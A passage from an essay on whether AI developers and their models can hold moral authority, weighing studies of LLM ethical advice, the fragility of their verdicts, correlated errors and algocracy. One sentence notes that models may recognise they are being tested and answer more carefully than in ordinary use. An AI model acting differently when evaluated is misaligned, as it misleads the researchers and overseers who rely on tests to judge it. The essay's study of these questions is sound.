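The example also assumes, generously, that everyone eventually agrees about which advice was bad. People usually don't, which is largely why Peter's conditions of evidence, identification and competence are hard to meet.

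### Is there enough evidence?

An engineer who says that a bridge will stand can point to tests of the steel and a long record of bridges that stood or fell. Schuster and Kilov use face recognition to explain what is missing in moral cases. People often disagree about whose face a blurry photograph shows. A program trained on clear photographs can still learn to identify blurry ones, and researchers can check it against photographs whose subject they know. They may find that it recognises Barack Obama even in blurry photographs but fails to recognise the former Australian prime minister Kevin Rudd even in clear ones.

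A model trained on easy moral cases might likewise extend what it learned to hard ones. But nobody has a set of euthanasia cases with known answers to check it against, so nobody can tell whether its verdict is more like the blurry Obama or the unfamiliar Rudd. By contrast, people can check a mathematical proof line by line, whoever or whatever produced it.

Researchers can gather good evidence on some questions about euthanasia, such as how well drugs control pain and how often people who ask to die change their minds. But to turn these findings into a rule, someone has to say how much suffering would justify how much risk to vulnerable patients, and people disagree about that. The evidence therefore cannot be unified in the way Peter's condition requires.

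The condition does hold for some moral questions. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue that reasonable people can disagree about most complex moral problems, but they make an exception for extreme cases. A company doesn't need a vote before its model condemns slavery, but it also has no special advantage on that question, because nearly everyone knows the answer.

A panel of ethicists would not do much better than a model. Schuster and Kilov point out that philosophers disagree about particular cases, principles and even what morality is. MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a medical ethicist's verdicts, could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed. Hollebrandse cites a large survey in which most philosophers rated their ability to analyse moral problems highly but were divided over whether they were good at judging them. So a panel could catch bad arguments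 about euthanasia, but this would not entitle it to settle the matter.

### How would the public recognise a moral expert?

People who cannot check an expert's reasoning look for credentials. Hollebrandse describes an objection by the philosopher Michael Cholbi, who thinks this method does not work for moral experts. We would expect a moral expert to live by her own advice, but plenty of people live faithfully by bad principles. Similarly, a developer can show that its model consistently follows the published rules without showing that the rules are good.

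Developers could instead point to studies in which people rate a model's moral advice. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked 299 US adults to rate moral evaluations without telling them which came from people and which from OpenAI's GPT-4. The participants rated GPT-4's more highly, but undergraduates wrote the human answers, and *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* argues that writing style explains the result.

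In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) compared GPT-4 with a stronger human adviser, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes The Ethicist column in the New York Times. They took 20 dilemmas published in the column after GPT-4's release and had GPT-4 answer them in Appiah's style. The answers were judged by 100 online participants, 69 business students and 17 academics and clergy with expertise in ethics, none of whom knew who had written which answer. Those who rated the answers one at a time found Appiah's and GPT-4's about equally useful. Those who compared them directly preferred GPT-4's answer 57% of the time. The experts preferred it 55.5% of the time, though there were too few of them to rule out chance.

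In a further experiment with 642 people, one group read only the dilemmas and said they would rather consult the AI for 27.4% of them. A second group read both answers with the authors named and found the AI's more useful in 46.8% of cases. A third group read the same answers without names and found the AI's more useful in 53.7% of cases, so naming the authors lowered the AI's share by about seven percentage points. The first group answered a differently worded question, which may explain part of the larger gap between it and the other two.

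This result is impressive for a model from 2023. But the judges rated usefulness, and advice can be useful, kind and well written without being right. According to Knowledge at Wharton, Appiah attributed the result to the AI's persuasiveness and its ability to find a "cultural average". Such an average may be a fair guide to whether you should invite your ex-husband to a wedding, but it is a poor one where the culture is divided or most people are wrong.

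People may also defer without recognising any expertise. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants received advice on whether to sacrifice one person to save five. They followed ChatGPT whether or not it gave an argument. In her 2016 chapter, Peter distinguishes legitimate epistemic authority from the merely de facto authority of someone who passes for an expert without being one. The experiment shows that a model can easily acquire de facto authority, so there is reason for caution about every study that measures approval.

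Meincke and colleagues suggest that organisations might let people weigh an AI's advice before they learn its source, although they worry that this could be manipulative. This might well make the advice more popular, but it would not help satisfy Peter's identification condition, because people cannot recognise an authority whose identity is hidden from them.

### What do tests of moral judgement show?

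Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tried to test models' judgement more directly in *Discerning What Matters*. They asked six models and a group of laypeople to respond to 12 short moral stories by identifying what mattered, weighing it, giving reasons, reaching a conclusion and saying what else they would need to know. A panel of 590 people compared the responses in pairs, and no model did significantly worse than the laypeople on any of the five tasks. But the stories came from published research, so the models might have met them in training, and the story writers had already picked out the relevant facts. When the researchers wrote new stories that buried the relevant facts among irrelevant details, several models did significantly worse than people at spotting what mattered. A developer's rules have to work in cases like these, such as when a patient mentions her illness only in passing.

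The way a person tells a story can also change a model's verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, gave four models 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers rewrote each account in several ways without changing the conflict itself.

- Small changes, such as removing a sentence, altered 7.5% of verdicts, which is roughly how often the models contradicted themselves anyway.
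- A change of viewpoint, such as retelling the story in the third person, altered 24.3%.
- Changes to the way the researchers asked for a verdict mattered most, and only 35.7% of verdicts stayed the same across three ways of asking.

The last figure probably exaggerates the problem, because one way of asking produced free-form advice that another model had to sort into five categories. Two people who sorted a sample of these answers agreed on only 66% of them. Human judges may also be sensitive to wording. Even so, a user who tells her story skilfully may get a different verdict from one who doesn't, and tempered equality is meant to prevent that sort of advantage.

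Training a model to argue better does not necessarily help. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports on a model that learned by scoring its own moral arguments. The model became more decisive, but when the researchers presented conflicts from each side in turn, it sided with the narrator both times in 44% of cases, barely down from 45.3% before training. It also became slightly more likely to accept a user's framing of a problem.

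AI models can share people's moral preferences but apply them more strongly. The Moral Machine presents dilemmas about a self-driving car with failed brakes, and researchers measure how much each feature of the victims affects the choice, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). People's preference for saving the larger group scores about 0.6. According to *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, GPT-4's exceeded 0.9, and the victims' gender had an effect of 0.4 on its choices, compared with 0.1 for people. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* found that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian, or more concerned with total welfare than with individual rights, from one version to the next. Even if one of those versions had been a moral authority, the public would have needed a way to identify it.

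A developer might make the more modest claim that its model can predict what the public thinks, so it doesn't need to ask. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a test in which two ChatGPT models predicted how 940 people had rated 60 actions. The predictions correlated with the real ratings but differed clearly from them for 52 of the 60 actions.

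Companies have since released far more capable models than most of those in these studies. The new ones may do much better, but that would be hard to show. Snoswell and colleagues reviewed 69 papers on models' moral competence and found that 75% compared the models' verdicts with some reference answer, often the opinions of paid online workers. On a contested question, a high score against those opinions shows only that the model agrees with the workers. Nearly all the ethical frameworks in the papers came from Western traditions, so the results are weak evidence of how well a model's judgement holds up across cultures. And 96% of the papers used fixed sets of cases, which a model may have seen in training. It may also recognise that it is being tested and answer more carefully than in ordinary use.

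*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that good answers to moral questions do not show moral understanding. This may matter less to Peter than it seems, because she denied authority to the panicking flight attendant for being right by luck, and a model that was right in thousands of varied cases would not be lucky. But nobody can establish such a record for euthanasia, because nobody can count the cases in which the model was right.

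### When the models agree

*Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) found that the models' moral reasoning was broadly similar. If five companies' models all gave the same answer about euthanasia, how much this apparent expert consensus proved would depend on whether the models met the independence condition of Condorcet's jury theorem.

Suppose five models each answer yes-or-no moral questions correctly 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, all five are right on 16.8% of questions and all five are wrong on 0.2%. When all five agree, they are right almost 99% of the time.

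Now suppose all five share a false assumption that makes them all wrong on a fifth of the questions. On the rest, each is right 87.5% of the time, independently of the others, so each still scores 70% overall. They are now all right on 41% of questions and all wrong on 20%. When they agree, they are right only 67% of the time, slightly less often than a single model.

Companies train their models on much of the same text, so shared errors of this kind are likely. Schuster and Kilov give the example of a society that glorifies youth and wrongly thinks it is right to endanger the old to protect the young. Everything its members write would teach models the same mistake, and adding more models or more text would not remove it. The models in that society resemble Dietrich's voters who all rely on one bad survey.

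### The threat of algocracy

Even a model that deserved its authority might govern people through decisions they could not understand. John Danaher, who writes about the ethics and law of technology, discusses this problem in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). He uses "algocracy" to mean government by algorithms, and he models his argument on Estlund's case against rule by experts.

1. Legitimate public decision-making must allow people to take part in it and to understand it.
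2. Decision-making by algorithms may severely limit both.
3. Reliance on algorithms may therefore threaten legitimacy.

People might be unable to follow an algorithm's reasoning even if its owner published everything, so secrecy is not the main difficulty. Schuster and Kilov imagine citizens who deliberate and vote on principles for a system that advises judges on sentencing. After training, the system recommends long sentences for minor drug offences. The citizens could not have foreseen this policy from the principles they chose, and they may not be able to find out how the system arrived at it.

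Danaher considers two responses to algocracy. People could resist it by refusing to use algorithmic decision systems, but they would lose the benefits. Or they could accommodate it, for instance by having humans review the decisions, but reviewers may not be able to keep up or understand what they are reviewing. He doubts that either response will work without sacrificing other things we value.

Peter's 2023 view implies that Danaher's first premise is too strong. Residents can owe deference to an engineer whose calculations they don't understand. But other engineers do understand them, which is one reason the residents can trust her. If no human can follow a model's reasoning, the public can judge it only by its track record. That may be enough for predicting floods, because everyone can see whether a flood happened. On questions of value, Danaher's premise holds on either of Peter's views,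 because the people who must live with the answer have a claim to take part in choosing it.

Others reply that judges and officials are opaque too. Schuster and Kilov accept this but do not want it to become an excuse for opaque AI, since researchers can examine the inside of an AI system in ways they cannot examine a mind. They propose treating AI systems like unelected officials, whose controversial decisions people often have reason to accept. Such officials answer indirectly to elected bodies and can give reasonable justifications that others can contest.

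This is a more practical form of accommodation than asking every citizen to understand the algorithm. But it works only if the justifications are the real ones, and none of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues reviewed had checked whether a model's stated reasons produced its verdicts. It would also fall short of Peter's early view, because the people affected could contest a rule after the developer made it but would have no part in deciding which question the rule should answer.

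### Which questions could someone settle alone?

Hollebrandse says that an engineer may give a neutral answer about whether a bridge can carry another lane, but her own values may affect which options she lists if you ask her what type of bridge to build. Economists face the same problem when they measure the cost of living, because they have to decide which goods a household needs to live well. Questions about AI mix facts and values in similar ways.

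| Question | Could someone have cognitive political authority? |
|---|---|
| Can users get past the filter that stops a model explaining how to make nerve gas? | Yes, if outside testers can check the developer's answer |
| How much harmless chemistry teaching should users lose to make the filter stricter? | Probably not, because people weigh safety and education differently |
| How often do drugs fail to control pain in the last weeks of life? | Yes, though doctors and researchers are better placed than the developer |
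| Should a model stay neutral on whether euthanasia should be legal? | No, on present evidence |
| Should a model condemn slavery? | Yes, but almost anyone can answer this, so the developer has no special claim |

A developer that knows its own filter best may be entitled to deference about whether the filter works. It has no such claim about what the filter should block, even though the same staff may handle both questions. It also has an interest in describing its choices as technical. For example, the staff who reported that 98% of their euthanasia answers were balanced could have called that a measurement, although someone had to decide what counted as balance. So the public needs to be able to dispute whether a question is technical, as well as how it is answered.

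A model that understood euthanasia better than people do would not need them to defer to it. It could present its arguments to an assembly, where the disabled campaigner, the hospice nurse and other critics could look for mistakes. If the arguments held up, the assembly could adopt the model's answer by an ordinary vote, and the decision would be legitimate on both of Peter's views.
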